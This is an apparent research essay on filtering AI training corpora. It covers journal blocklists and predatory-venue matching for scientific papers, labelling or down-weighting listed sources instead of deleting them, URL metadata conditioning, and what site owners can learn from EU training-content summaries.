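Common Crawl used both human annotators and a language model to select websites as starting points for its own crawling. It discarded a domain if either rejected it, choosing to "risk a false positive". It also dropped sites that seemed unreachable, which left 19,001 domains. Requiring both to approve a site keeps out more bad sites than relying on one, but it also rejects more good ones. If the annotators and the model each wrongly rejected 5% of good sites independently, almost 10% of good sites would be lost.

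## Journal lists as filters for scientific training text

Developers often collect scientific papers from repositories and catalogues, separately from web pages. A filter based on Beall's List or one of its successors would apply at that stage. Developers of open scientific corpora don't seem to use such a filter yet.

### Do corpus developers filter by journal?

S2ORC, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 81.1 million English-language papers. *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes removing records that had no title, no authors, fewer than 100 characters of text, or a main language other than English. Of the 95.5 million records removed, 80.0 million had too little text. The metadata has a journal field, so a journal filter would have been fairly easy to add.

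A later corpus, *peS2o* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023), adapts S2ORC for training language models. Full papers had to have at least 500 words and five paragraphs. They also had to date from after 1969, because older papers often contain scanning errors. The released records omit the journal's name, but a user can look it up from the paper's identifier.

Two corpora from 2025 selected papers by copyright licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes taking 6.3 million openly licensed papers from peS2o, and others from arXiv and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. *Common Corpus* (2025) used papers from OpenAlex that had any of three open licences. OpenAlex has since added information about which trusted lists include each journal. Predatory journals are mostly open access, so a licence rule probably does little to keep their papers out. It may even increase their share of the corpus by excluding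 most subscription papers.

For *SciLaD* (2025), Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues downloaded more than 31 million PDFs through Unpaywall, a directory of free papers, and added others from arXiv and medical archives. They kept English papers, applied general rules about text quality and removed near-duplicates, which left 11 million papers.

None of these five corpora appears to use a list of suspect journals. Other developers may use one without disclosing it, but for now journal filtering is best treated as a proposal. There is a precedent outside AI. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* (Eykens, Guns and colleagues, 2019) describes five yearly screenings of a Flemish database that helps determine how much funding universities receive.

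### How a journal filter would work

A program that filters papers with a journal blocklist must first identify the journal each paper came from. It can use the journal's ISSN or the paper's DOI, a permanent code that leads to a public record of the paper and usually of its journal. If the paper comes with neither, the program has to rely on the journal's name as somebody typed it. It then looks for the journal on the blocklist and drops the paper if it finds a match.

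Each identifier can fail. Only 64% of the papers in S2ORC have a DOI, and a journal can have different ISSNs for its print and online editions. Names vary much more. Florath collected over 170 ways of writing the name of one AI conference, AAAI.

Good metadata for the papers also doesn't help much if the blocklist contains only names. Florath's software got no ISSNs from Beall's List or from Algeria's national list of predatory journals, so it had to match their entries by name.

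### What Florath's measurements mean for a filter

Florath tested this kind of matching on the references in 167,727 papers submitted to arXiv in 2025. These papers cited 8.7 million entries in their bibliography files. Florath's own program, Aletheia-Probe, checked each venue against 22 sources, including nine lists of suspected predatory venues and eight of legitimate ones. It labelled a venue predatory only if it appeared on at least one of the nine lists and the evidence against it outweighed the evidence in its favour.

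Only 5,911 of the cited entries, or 0.068%, matched any of the nine lists. At that rate, a filter would remove about 7,500 of SciLaD's 11 million papers. The real number could be much higher, because predatory journals may account for a smaller share of citations than of published papers. The papers Florath studied were mostly in computer science, physics and mathematics, so they provide little evidence about medicine.

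Another 26% of the entries had no confident match in any source. Florath calculated that if 1% of these were predatory, the number of entries labelled predatory would rise from 2,197 to 24,894. But many of the unmatched entries named well-known venues in a short form, such as "NeurIPS" or "Phys. Rev. D". A filter that kept only papers from listed journals would drop papers labelled this way unless its list included the abbreviations. This problem should be less common in publishers' metadata than in bibliographies typed by authors.

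Florath also measured how well other evidence supported each list. For every match, the program excluded that list and assessed the venue using the remaining sources.

| List | Matching references | Still judged predatory without that list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kscien, publishers | 102 | 98.0% |
| predatoryjournals.org | 121 | 94.2% |
| Beall's List | 2,320 | 63.6% |
| Kscien, standalone journals | 2,202 | 61.9% |
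| Algeria's national list | 4,125 | 19.8% |
| India's cloned journals, group II | 229 | 2.2% |
| Kscien, conferences | 53 | 0% |
| Two other Indian lists | 37 | 0% |

These percentages measure agreement, which can differ from accuracy. Kscien drew on Beall's List, so some of the agreement between them may come from copying. Kscien's conference list was the only one of the nine devoted to conferences, so its entries were unlikely to appear on the others even if they were correct.

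Which journal lists a corpus developer uses largely determines what the filter removes. Leaving out only Algeria's list would cut the number of matches from 5,911 to 2,961.

A rule requiring negative assessments from two sources would have flagged 13,396 references, six times as many as Florath's weighted verdict. Some of those assessments came from automatic checks of publication patterns, and the rule ignored any evidence that the venue was legitimate.

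Mistaken identity is a more serious problem. The program initially labelled 2,723 references predatory. Florath then compared ISSNs and found that the program had matched 534 of these references (19.6%) to evidence about a different venue. Half of the 2,723 had no ISSN, and among the rest the error rate was 39.4%. Most of these errors are inferred, because in 488 cases the matched record had no ISSN of its own but the reference's ISSN belonged to a separate record with the same name.

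One such mistake could do a lot of damage. Algeria's list includes the *Journal of Scientific Computing*, which is the name of a genuine Springer Nature journal, but the web address it gives seems to belong to a clone with a different ISSN. Florath traced 1,719 references that had matched this entry, and all were to the genuine journal. They made up 29% of all matches with the nine lists.

Aletheia-Probe did not label these references predatory because at least seven other sources supported the journal. A filter that checked only the journal's name would have deleted every paper from the real journal.

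Comparing ISSNs would have prevented this mistake, but it cannot expose clones that copy the real journal's ISSN. In a database of 455 hijacked journals, 370 of the counterfeits did so. Florath decided not to publish a list of predatory or legitimate venues, which a corpus filter would need, because these identity problems would make the list look more precise than it was.

### A classifier in place of a list

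A program by Daniel Acuña and colleagues uses a journal's website and publication record to predict whether the journal is questionable, so it can assess journals that no curator has examined. According to Physics World, the researchers trained it on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 that the DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. They then ran it on 15,191 journals from Unpaywall, the directory that SciLaD's developers used to find papers.

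The table shows the reported results. The last figure follows from the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questionable journals | 1,092 | about 1,780 |
| Legitimate journals | 345 | about 11,970 |

About 76% of the program's flags were correct, but it found only 38% of the questionable journals and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the legitimate ones. As a corpus filter, it would leave most questionable journals in and remove several hundred legitimate ones.

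These numbers are partly projections. According to Lius's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, the researchers estimated the program's accuracy by repeatedly holding back some of the DOAJ journals during training and testing it on those. Human experts reviewed only a subset of the suspicious journals, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025).

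Users can change how readily the program flags a journal. A setting that wrongly flags fewer journals also misses more questionable ones, according to Enssib's *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle aider à détecter les revues aux pratiques discutables*.

The program mostly copies the judgement of the DOAJ's reviewers and extends it to more journals. These reviewers are more than 100 volunteers from nearly 50 countries who work from published criteria, which is a much better starting point than one librarian's opinion. The program also shows which features led to each verdict, so a person can check it.

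The directory's decisions are still imperfect labels. Florath found that 16% of the withdrawn journals that could be checked were back in the DOAJ. Some had probably improved, and others may never have deserved removal. At that rate, about 410 of the 2,536 journals labelled questionable in Acuña's training data would now be back in the directory.

The DOAJ also removes journals for reasons other than predatory publishing. Florath looked at 4,352 journals that the directory had withdrawn for not following best practice and found only 4.9% of them on any of the nine lists of predatory journals. A filter trained on the DOAJ's removals could therefore exclude very different journals than one based on Beall's List.

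Some of the program's clues also appear in Beall's criteria, such as grammatical errors on a journal's website. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* reports spelling or grammar mistakes on 66% of presumed predatory journals' homepages, compared with 6% for other open-access journals and 3% for subscription journals. But anyone can now use generative AI to write a polished website, and *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* warns that crude websites and poor language no longer identify bad journals reliably. A program trained on older websites may become less accurate as publishers replace them.

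The program also uses how often a journal's authors cite themselves and how often other researchers cite them. Journals that publish dishonest work may do badly on these measures, but so may an honest journal whose authors are early in their careers or work in a small field. The program could therefore repeat some of the bias in Beall's labels against poorer countries, even though a journal's country is not one of its inputs.

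Acuña wants people to make the final decision, which is feasible for journals. At half an hour each, one reviewer could check the 1,437 flagged journals in about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks, but would miss the 1,780 questionable journals that the program had not flagged. No team could check millions of blocked websites in the same way.

### Fake papers that a blocklist would miss

The main reason to filter by journal is that some journals will publish almost anything, including papers written by ChatGPT with invented references. Acuña told Lius that the journals his program had identified contained "tens, maybe hundreds, of thousands of articles". SciLaD includes papers from the same directory, so it probably contains some of these articles.

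A journal blocklist can filter out a fake paper only if the paper names a journal already on the list. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found 1,655 fake papers that named no listed journal. The papers were on Zenodo, a repository operated by CERN. Anyone with a free account can create a DOI there, according to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*. The papers' most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, a name that some of Anthropic's Claude models often chose when asked to invent an expert.

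The papers were attributed to two journals that Brzozowski and Chung could not find in Crossref, a major registry of scholarly publications. An allowlist of journal names would have excluded them. Matching by ISSN might not have, because a website for one of the supposed journals displayed the ISSN of a real Chinese journal.

The publication dates were false too. The records gave years from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of the DOIs were registered in March and April 2026. A developer who tried to avoid machine-written text by keeping only papers from before ChatGPT's release could admit some of these papers if the filter relied on the stated dates. The DOI's registration date is safer because the uploader cannot change it.

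As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar, the catalogue behind S2ORC, had indexed none of the 1,655 papers, and they would make up only a tiny part of a corpus of 11 million. They matter more as evidence of how easily someone can get around a journal list. One uploader, or a small group, seems to have added about 25 a day for two months.

### Sound papers in weak journals

Jennifer Byrne, who studies research integrity at the University of Sydney, told Lius that good papers can appear in questionable journals and bad papers in good ones. Some researchers choose a questionable journal because they cannot afford the fees elsewhere. Byrne is more worried about problem journals that look respectable and belong to reputable publishers.

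A publisher's record can change, as Hindawi's did. Two of its journals rejected Bohannon's fake cancer paper in 2013, but in 2023 the company retracted more than 8,000 articles from paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers for sale. Neither permanently blocking nor permanently allowing Hindawi would have been appropriate. A journal filter would need to record which years a listing covered, and even then it would treat all the papers from those years alike.

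Even a list that identifies bad journals fairly well can leave most bad papers in a corpus. Suppose a corpus has a million papers, 20,000 of them from listed journals, and half of those 20,000 are worthless, compared with 2% of the rest. The blocklist would remove 10,000 worthless papers and 10,000 sound ones. It would leave 19,600 worthless papers, almost twice as many as it removed.

A developer could remove retracted papers individually, which would exclude the 8,000 from Hindawi and keep the rest. But retraction depends on a journal admitting its mistakes. Florath cites a count in which only 46 of 1,511 standalone journals on Beall's List had retracted anything as of 2022. Retraction records therefore work best for respectable journals and are almost useless for those that blocklists are meant to catch.

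### Would junk papers harm a model?

Filtering by journal is certain to lose some papers, so it matters how much the model benefits. QS Insights Magazine raises the possibility that fake science will remain in AI models indefinitely. Brzozowski told 404 Media that text containing the invented names was already feeding back into models that train on the internet. Neither measured the effect on a model's answers.

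SciLaD provides a little indirect evidence. Foppiano and colleagues trained a small model on papers they had not filtered by journal, and it performed about as well as other scientific models of its size, so any junk papers in the corpus did not badly harm its performance. But the tests involved tasks such as finding the names of diseases and chemicals in a text. A model could do well on these even if it had learned false claims from the papers, such as that a useless drug cures cancer.

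A better experiment would train two models, one on a full collection and one on the same collection without the papers from suspect journals. The researchers would replace the removed papers with others on similar subjects, so that both models trained on the same amount of text. They would then ask both models about specific true and false claims in the removed papers.

Fake papers would probably have the largest effect on subjects with few papers. A dozen fake trials of a common blood-pressure drug would be a small part of the training text about it, but a dozen fake papers about a chemical from one species of lichen might be nearly all of it. Wrongly removing a journal would also matter most for such subjects, for instance if it were the only journal that had recorded a river's floods.

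### Judging papers one at a time

Some developers already judge individual papers. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes filtering arXiv papers at two levels of strictness. For further pretraining, a small model rejected only clearly defective papers, leaving about 1.8 million. For later fine-tuning, a language model scored papers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as technical soundness, novelty, evidence and writing. The developers discarded papers that scored below 8, leaving about 356,000, then reduced these to 218,000 to balance the subjects.

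This method can retain a good paper published in a bad journal, and it does not depend on identifying the journal correctly. However, the selection then depends on the model that gives the scores. Rewarding novelty could count against a careful replication, and rewarding good writing could favour a fluent fake over an honest paper in awkward English.

The scoring model may also lack the evidence that a paper is flawed. Many corpora, including peS2o, remove figures from papers, so a model could not detect that the graph in Bohannon's fake paper contradicted the text. It might still detect the flawed comparison between treated and untreated cells if the paper described its methods in enough detail.

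Other warning signs appear only when someone compares many papers. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* recommends watching for overused public datasets and stock phrases. One paper linking a nutrient to a disease in a national health survey may be sound, but hundreds that change only the nutrient and the disease suggest mass production. A model that scores each paper separately would not detect this pattern.

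A developer could use a journal list to decide which papers to examine more closely. In the invented corpus, a developer who could check only 20,000 papers would find 10,000 worthless ones by checking those in listed journals, compared with about 590 in a random sample of the whole corpus. The developer could then keep the 10,000 sound papers. If a journal were listed wrongly, checking its sound papers would take some time, but an accurate check would keep them in the corpus.

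## Labelling or weighting sources instead of removing them

Developers can use a journal list to choose which papers to check, instead of treating a listing as a final verdict. Those who cannot check anything still do not have to delete listed sources. They can keep a listed page and label it, so that whoever trains on the corpus decides how to use it. They can also sample listed sources less often, or show the model where each text came from so that it can learn to treat sources differently.

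### Labels in place of deletion

OSCAR carries UT1's adult category as a label. It also has labels for documents that have very few lines, consist mostly of short lines, or contain too many symbols. Abadji and colleagues call these labels "non-destructive filters". They could label aggressively because a wrongly labelled document stays in the corpus.

Even when a label is correct, developers have to judge whether the page suits their purpose. Abadji and colleagues agreed with the "explicit" label on some French pages, but many of those pages were educational and well written. A developer might want them for a sexual-health chatbot but would not want them for a children's reading app.

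*GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) did the same for a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. It left removal to users mainly because of UT1's wrong entries. It also added a label for religious websites, which supply much of the text in some small languages. Dropping religious pages might improve the balance of an English corpus, but it would remove 44% of the documents in languages that have between 10 and 99 documents each.

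RedPajama-V2 is much larger, with 113 billion documents in five languages. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes 46 measurements that accompany the documents in a large part of the dataset. One counts matches with Shutterstock's word list, and another records whether UT1 lists the page's domain. Users download the text and the measurements, then write their own rules. One rule might keep a page only if UT1 does not list its domain and a program identifies its language with at least 65% confidence. Users can later change a rule and run the selection again.

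Keeping the text also let Weber and colleagues compare filters. They trained models of 468 million parameters on differently filtered versions of one crawl, and the average scores ranged from 36.2 to 37.6. They did not test the UT1 label, but their corpus would make it fairly easy to train one model with the labelled pages and another without them.

Common Crawl now offers labels based on GneissWeb, the IBM corpus made from FineWeb. Users can select pages that meet GneissWeb's quality standard or that cover a subject such as medicine. The labels are available for individual pages as well as whole hosts, which should help with blogging platforms. However, if the quality label only records whether a page is in GneissWeb, a page on a site that FineWeb's blocklist wrongly removed will appear to have failed GneissWeb's quality test, even though the test was never applied to it.

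### What users do with the labels

Readers treated Beall's Watchlist as a second blocklist, and some users of RedPajama-V2, including Lucie's developers, treat that dataset's labels in much the same way. *Suri* (2024), on a dataset for teaching models to write long texts, describes keeping only pages whose UT1 value was 0. *LiLiuM* (2024), on eBay's language models, also lists the UT1 label among the signals used to filter RedPajama-V2.

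*Suri* describes the UT1 value as a code for the domain's categories, so a user could in principle delete one category and keep another. Keeping only entries with a value of zero discards that information.

*Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) describes a small model, trained on adult content from UT1, that scores how closely a document resembles that content. The developers deleted documents that scored too high. This method can catch pornography on unlisted sites and spare harmless pages on listed ones. But if the training text included articles from têtu, the French LGBT magazine that UT1 lists as adult, the filter could learn to reject similar articles anywhere on the web.

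The developers of Salamandra, another family of models, used a score of this kind to filter a version of OSCAR. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), they did not keep the raw data, so correcting a mistake would mean going back to OSCAR. *mOSCAR* (2024), which covers a related corpus of text and images, describes no such label for adult content. The corpus's developers deleted any document with a piece of text that matched a pattern for such content, which removed 0.5% of documents on average.

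These examples may exaggerate how often users delete everything labelled, because a developer who ignores a label has little reason to mention it. Still, deleting all the labelled pages takes one line of code, whereas keeping the good ones requires someone to look for them. Labelling has an advantage over the Watchlist because each user deletes pages only from their own copy, and the next user can choose differently.

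### Sampling a source less often

Weighting avoids an all-or-nothing choice. In the invented corpus of a million papers, listed journals had published 10,000 worthless papers and 10,000 sound ones. A developer who sampled those journals at a quarter of the normal rate would train on about 2,500 of each. Half of the papers sampled from those journals would still be worthless. But if the *Journal of River Studies* had published forty papers on floods, about ten would remain.

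Developers already give more weight to some kinds of text. *Think Twice* (2026) describes training two models on a corpus of 805 billion tokens in three phases. The first 69% was a broad mixture of web pages, books, papers and code. The next 26% had extra mathematics, science and software engineering, and the last 5% was mostly curated technical writing and proofs. Developers can weight text this way without accusing a particular website.

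Setting a weight for each website is riskier. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) examines an automatic method that favours sites whose text is easier to predict for models with high test scores. The method could drop wikipedia.org, and it raised theguardian.com from 0.12% of the data to 1.12%. On two tests, the resulting model did worse than one trained on randomly chosen pages. Discarding Wikipedia is clearly a flaw, even though the researchers who reported it were promoting a rival method that scores individual pages.

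### Telling the model where a text came from

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit to explain how a source label changes this task. Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the text so far and average its predictions:

P(next word) = P(next word if Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia) + P(next word if Reddit) × P(Reddit)

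Suppose a text opens with a person's name, and the next word is "was" 20% of the time on Wikipedia but 1% of the time on Reddit. A model that assigns a 70% probability to the text being from Wikipedia and 30% to Reddit gives "was" a probability of 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 1%, or 14.3%. If the text is labelled "Wikipedia", the model can predict 20%.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a label could help a model store facts. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each containing six facts, such as birth date, birth city and university. Because they had generated the facts themselves, they could calculate how many bits of information a model stored per parameter.

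Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk, so that seven eighths of the training text described people from a separate pool of 100 million. These people came up so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. In some runs, every useful biography began with a special token. The table compares the useful knowledge stored with that of a model trained on each useful fact 100 times, with no junk. A dash means Allen-Zhu and Li reported no result.

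| Times the model saw each useful fact | With junk, no label | With junk, useful text labelled |
|---:|---|---|
| 100 | One twentieth | One half |
| 300 | One third | The same |
| 600 | Two thirds | — |
| 1,000 | About three quarters | — |

The model learned to prefer labelled text during training, without instructions to do so. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a domain name such as wikipedia.org would work the same way on real pages.

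However, deleting the junk would have worked better. After training on each fact 100 times, the model trained without junk stored twice as much as the labelled one, with an eighth as much training text. To match it, the labelled model needed 24 times as much text. Labels are therefore most useful when nobody can reliably say which text is junk.

Labelling the junk instead of the useful text also worked. Allen-Zhu and Li thought this impractical because real junk comes from so many websites that it would be hard to give it all one label. A blocklist can give it one label, though with mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test how mistaken labels would affect the result.

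Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labelling on real web pages. They put each page's address before its text, in a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests. Without addresses, a model averaged 55.7 after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Models of 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also improved with addresses, although the team ran each experiment only once.

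Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well. The benefit seems to have come from labelling which pages shared a site, regardless of what the names meant. A web address is also a fact about a page, so nobody has to decide whether gardenforum.example is respectable before using it as a label.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because they used different data and tests. But labelling pages with their full web addresses did help when the researchers mixed in unlabelled pages throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, the resulting model matched an ordinary one trained on all 100 billion.

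*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same set-up to test more detailed labels. The table combines the two studies' results on nine tests.

| Label before each text | Average score |
|---|---:|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Web address, using Gao and colleagues' method | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3 |
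| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3 |

Only the detailed labels helped. A UT1 label that just shows whether a site is listed is cruder than any of those tested, so it would probably do little to speed up training.

The scores in the table come from prompts that included five worked examples. With no examples, the model trained on addresses scored 46.9, almost the same as the ordinary model's 46.7. One explanation, from Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, is that a model that gets labels during training may not learn to infer the source from a short prompt. They trained models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars and labelled half of the sentences with the rules that produced them. Given the first five symbols of a sentence, an ordinary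 model completed it correctly 81% of the time, but the model trained with the fullest labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two did about equally well.

Work from 2026 is more favourable to labelling. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that models given labels for a text's origin in both training and testing were better at predicting text from the matching continent. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a large open model with the content type, language, domain and source placed before each text. The model's developers evidently thought this worthwhile, but that is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

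A larger gap in the evidence is that Gao and colleagues and both of Fan's teams used web text that other developers had already filtered. Their results suggest that labels can help a model learn from fairly good text, but they don't show that labelling makes it safe to keep the pages that developers now delete.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It describes adding text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, to the C4 dataset. Adding more 4chan text made the models' output more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text produced less toxic output. This may be because a model can avoid toxic text more easily once it has learned to recognize it.

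Labels can help with this kind of steering. Gao and colleagues found that starting a prompt with en.wikipedia.org reduced toxic output several-fold. But a user can also type boards.4chan.org, which lowered their model's scores on four tests. *Steerable by Design* describes a partial remedy, which is to supply the label through a separate channel that prompt text cannot change.

### What a wrong label costs

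A developer who decides that têtu does not belong in the adult category can remove the label from the site's OSCAR documents in minutes. If an earlier filter had deleted those documents, the developer would have to find the pages in the original crawl and process them again. However, correcting the label after a model has finished training does not change what the model learned.

*DebugLM* (2026) describes training a model to name, on request, the dataset behind its answer. That could help a developer trace bad answers to a source that should have been removed, but it would not reveal that a good source was missing.

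Deletion depends heavily on accurate labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that adding deliberate errors to the labels made filtering substantially worse, but also that even poor classifiers can become good filters. Classifiers that judged individual tokens coped better with low-quality labels than those that judged whole documents. This suggests that removing only the part of a page that caused the problem is another alternative to deleting the whole page.

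Showing the model a wrong label can also cause harm that deleting the page would not. If every têtu page began with the word "adult", a model could learn to associate ordinary articles about same-sex marriage with pornography. Using the web address as the label avoids passing on the wrong label.

With UT1 labels, the same curator still decides which sites to list, and usually gives no reason. Labels in a published corpus also go out of date. Users can look up the addresses in a newer copy of UT1, but they have to know the old labels need checking.

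### When deletion is the better choice

Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to hold even if it is labelled, and publishing a labelled corpus that contains it would spread it further. Copyright can also force a removal. Weber and colleagues removed Books3, a collection of books, from the first version of RedPajama because of copyright issues.

It is also better to delete pages that exist only to spread malware, because their text is rarely worth learning from and a model could repeat their links to users. If hackers took over a legitimate site, a developer can delete the pages crawled after the attack and keep the earlier ones. Deletion is also safer when the aim is to stop a model from learning something dangerous, since the model can still learn it from a labelled page.

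Storing everything costs money too. RedPajama-V2 takes up 270 terabytes, compared with 2.8 for the public part of RefinedWeb. A small team may have to delete most of what it collects, but it can record each deleted page's address, the list that flagged it and the date. The record takes up far less space than the pages and would let someone find a mistake and recover the text from Common Crawl. For illegal material, the record should stay private, because publishing it would help people find the material.

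## 2025 and 2026: what an excluded site can find out and contest

A record of deleted pages helps only if somebody checks it for mistakes, and the owner of a missing site usually has the most reason to check. Suppose spammers once filled a few threads with links to pornography on gardenforum.example, the invented forum with the pruning advice. Someone reported the forum to UT1, and it went into the adult category. The moderators deleted the spam within a week, but the forum is still listed.

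### Finding the listing

Nobody tells the owner when a corpus leaves the forum out, and the forum's traffic doesn't change. An owner who suspects exclusion can check the open corpora. OSCAR and RedPajama-V2 kept listed pages and labelled them, so the forum's posts could still be there with the UT1 label. FineWeb is harder to check, because another filter might have removed the forum or Common Crawl might never have visited it. The owner would have to find the forum in Common Crawl's public index, and then in a copy of UT1 from around the time FineWeb was filtered. If it appeared in both, the blocklist would be the most likely explanation for its absence from FineWeb.

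Few owners of gardening forums could do this without help, especially as developers seldom report which copy of UT1 they used. An owner who succeeded would learn the forum's category but not why it was listed.

### How far a correction travels

The owner can report the mistake to Prigent, who maintains UT1. If Prigent agrees that the forum is harmless, deleting the entry takes a minute. The table shows what happens to the correction after that.

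| Where the mistake has spread | What happens after UT1 drops the entry |
|---|---|
| Firewalls that download updates | The forum opens again after the next update |
| A copy of UT1 saved by a corpus developer | Nothing, until the developer downloads a new one |
| A filtered corpus, such as FineWeb | Nothing, unless its developers process the forum's pages again |
| A corpus made from FineWeb, such as GneissWeb | Nothing, unless its developers add the restored pages too |
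| A model trained on any of these corpora | Nothing, unless its developers train it further or replace it |

A developer who builds a new corpus with the corrected list could recover even the forum's old posts, because Common Crawl keeps its earlier crawls. But few teams would publish a new version of an existing corpus to restore one website.

### What closed developers disclose

The owner can learn much less about the models behind the leading chatbots. Companies that release a general-purpose AI model in the EU must now publish a summary of its training content, using a European Commission template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family all use it. The table gives the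 companies' answers about websites and filtering.

| | Most relevant domains crawled | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" | "Filtered for quality and safety", with a US list of piracy sites as one signal |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Kinds of site, such as "math sites", and endings such as .com | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content |
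| Google, July 2026 | Public websites in "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" | "Quality filtering" and safety filtering |

None of the three companies names a website in its answer about domains, so the forum's owner could not tell whether they had used UT1, a list of their own or no list of adult sites. Google writes that its process "may also involve" filtering out pornographic content, which leaves open whether any such filtering took place. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is vaguer and mentions only "a variety of techniques" for processing its datasets.

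The forum's server logs might help a little, since Anthropic states in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* that website operators can easily identify visits from its crawler. But a visit shows only that Anthropic collected a page, which it might have filtered out afterwards. And a lack of visits doesn't show that the forum's text was excluded, because Anthropic and OpenAI also train on text from Common Crawl.

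In 2025, one private list of this kind became public by accident, when a document leaked from Surge AI, a contractor that worked on training data for Anthropic's Claude. The document listed websites to use and to avoid in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, rather than in pretraining. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that Surge took the document offline, and that Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list, which Surge had reportedly created independently. If that is right, the owner of a barred site could have asked Anthropic and been told honestly that no such list existed.

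Developers of open models tend to disclose more. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored summaries against 242 criteria. By January 2026 they had found only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, scored highest. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 did particularly well on public data sources. The part on public data sources is the most useful to the forum's owner, who can search a dataset once its name is public.

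The large companies have since published summaries, mostly without the details. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin group where two of the three researchers work, reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not which of its crawls they had used, so a site owner would not know which ones to check. According to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, the group had found 80 summaries by December and thought that 46 models still lacked one. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C, and gave both a D+ for usefulness.

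### The EU's blocklist for piracy

Two EU documents, a code of practice and a template, deal with which websites developers use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the code is voluntary and the template is mandatory.

Peukert and Castets-Renard led the work on the copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it promise not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright and related rights on a commercial scale". The chapter also provides for an EU web page with links to the official lists of such sites.

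This amounts to a blocklist, but a court or authority has to rule against a site before it goes on the official lists. A developer cannot add a site to them because it looks amateurish or because somebody complained, and the site's owner can at least find out who made the decision. The commitment also applies to sites recognised as infringing "at the time of web-crawling", so a site that gets its listing overturned should be open to the next crawl. It may still lose some text for good, because a ban on crawling, unlike a filter applied to Common Crawl, leaves the developer without a copy of the old pages to restore.

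Requiring a finding by a court or public authority before a site can be listed makes the list short and slow to update. If Beall had needed a court ruling before he listed a publisher, he could not have warned anyone about OMICS until November 2017, ten months after he gave up the list. Copyright owners objected to the code for this reason. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish anti-piracy group, complained in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that AI companies could scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one. The final code kept the requirement. It misses more pirate sites but wrongly excludes fewer legitimate ones, which is sensible for a list that companies across the industry are supposed to follow.

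OpenAI has signed the code but describes using a different list. To help filter GPT-6 Astra's data, it used the "Notorious Markets" list published by the US Trade Representative, a government agency. OpenAI describes the sites it looks for in nearly the same words as the code, but leaves out the European courts and authorities. It calls the list "a signal", so other evidence may count too, and it doesn't name the sites it excluded. It may also follow the European lists without mentioning them. But an owner whose site was excluded because of the American list could not contest that by winning a case in Europe.

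The code does require companies to let copyright owners complain electronically, and to respond in a "diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time". The forum's owner may well own the copyright in some of the posts. However, the procedure covers breaches of the code's commitments, and the copyright chapter contains no commitment to include anybody's text, so a company that wrongly blocks a forum has not breached that chapter.

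### The list of domains that companies must publish

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers what went into the training data. A company must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled and used, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

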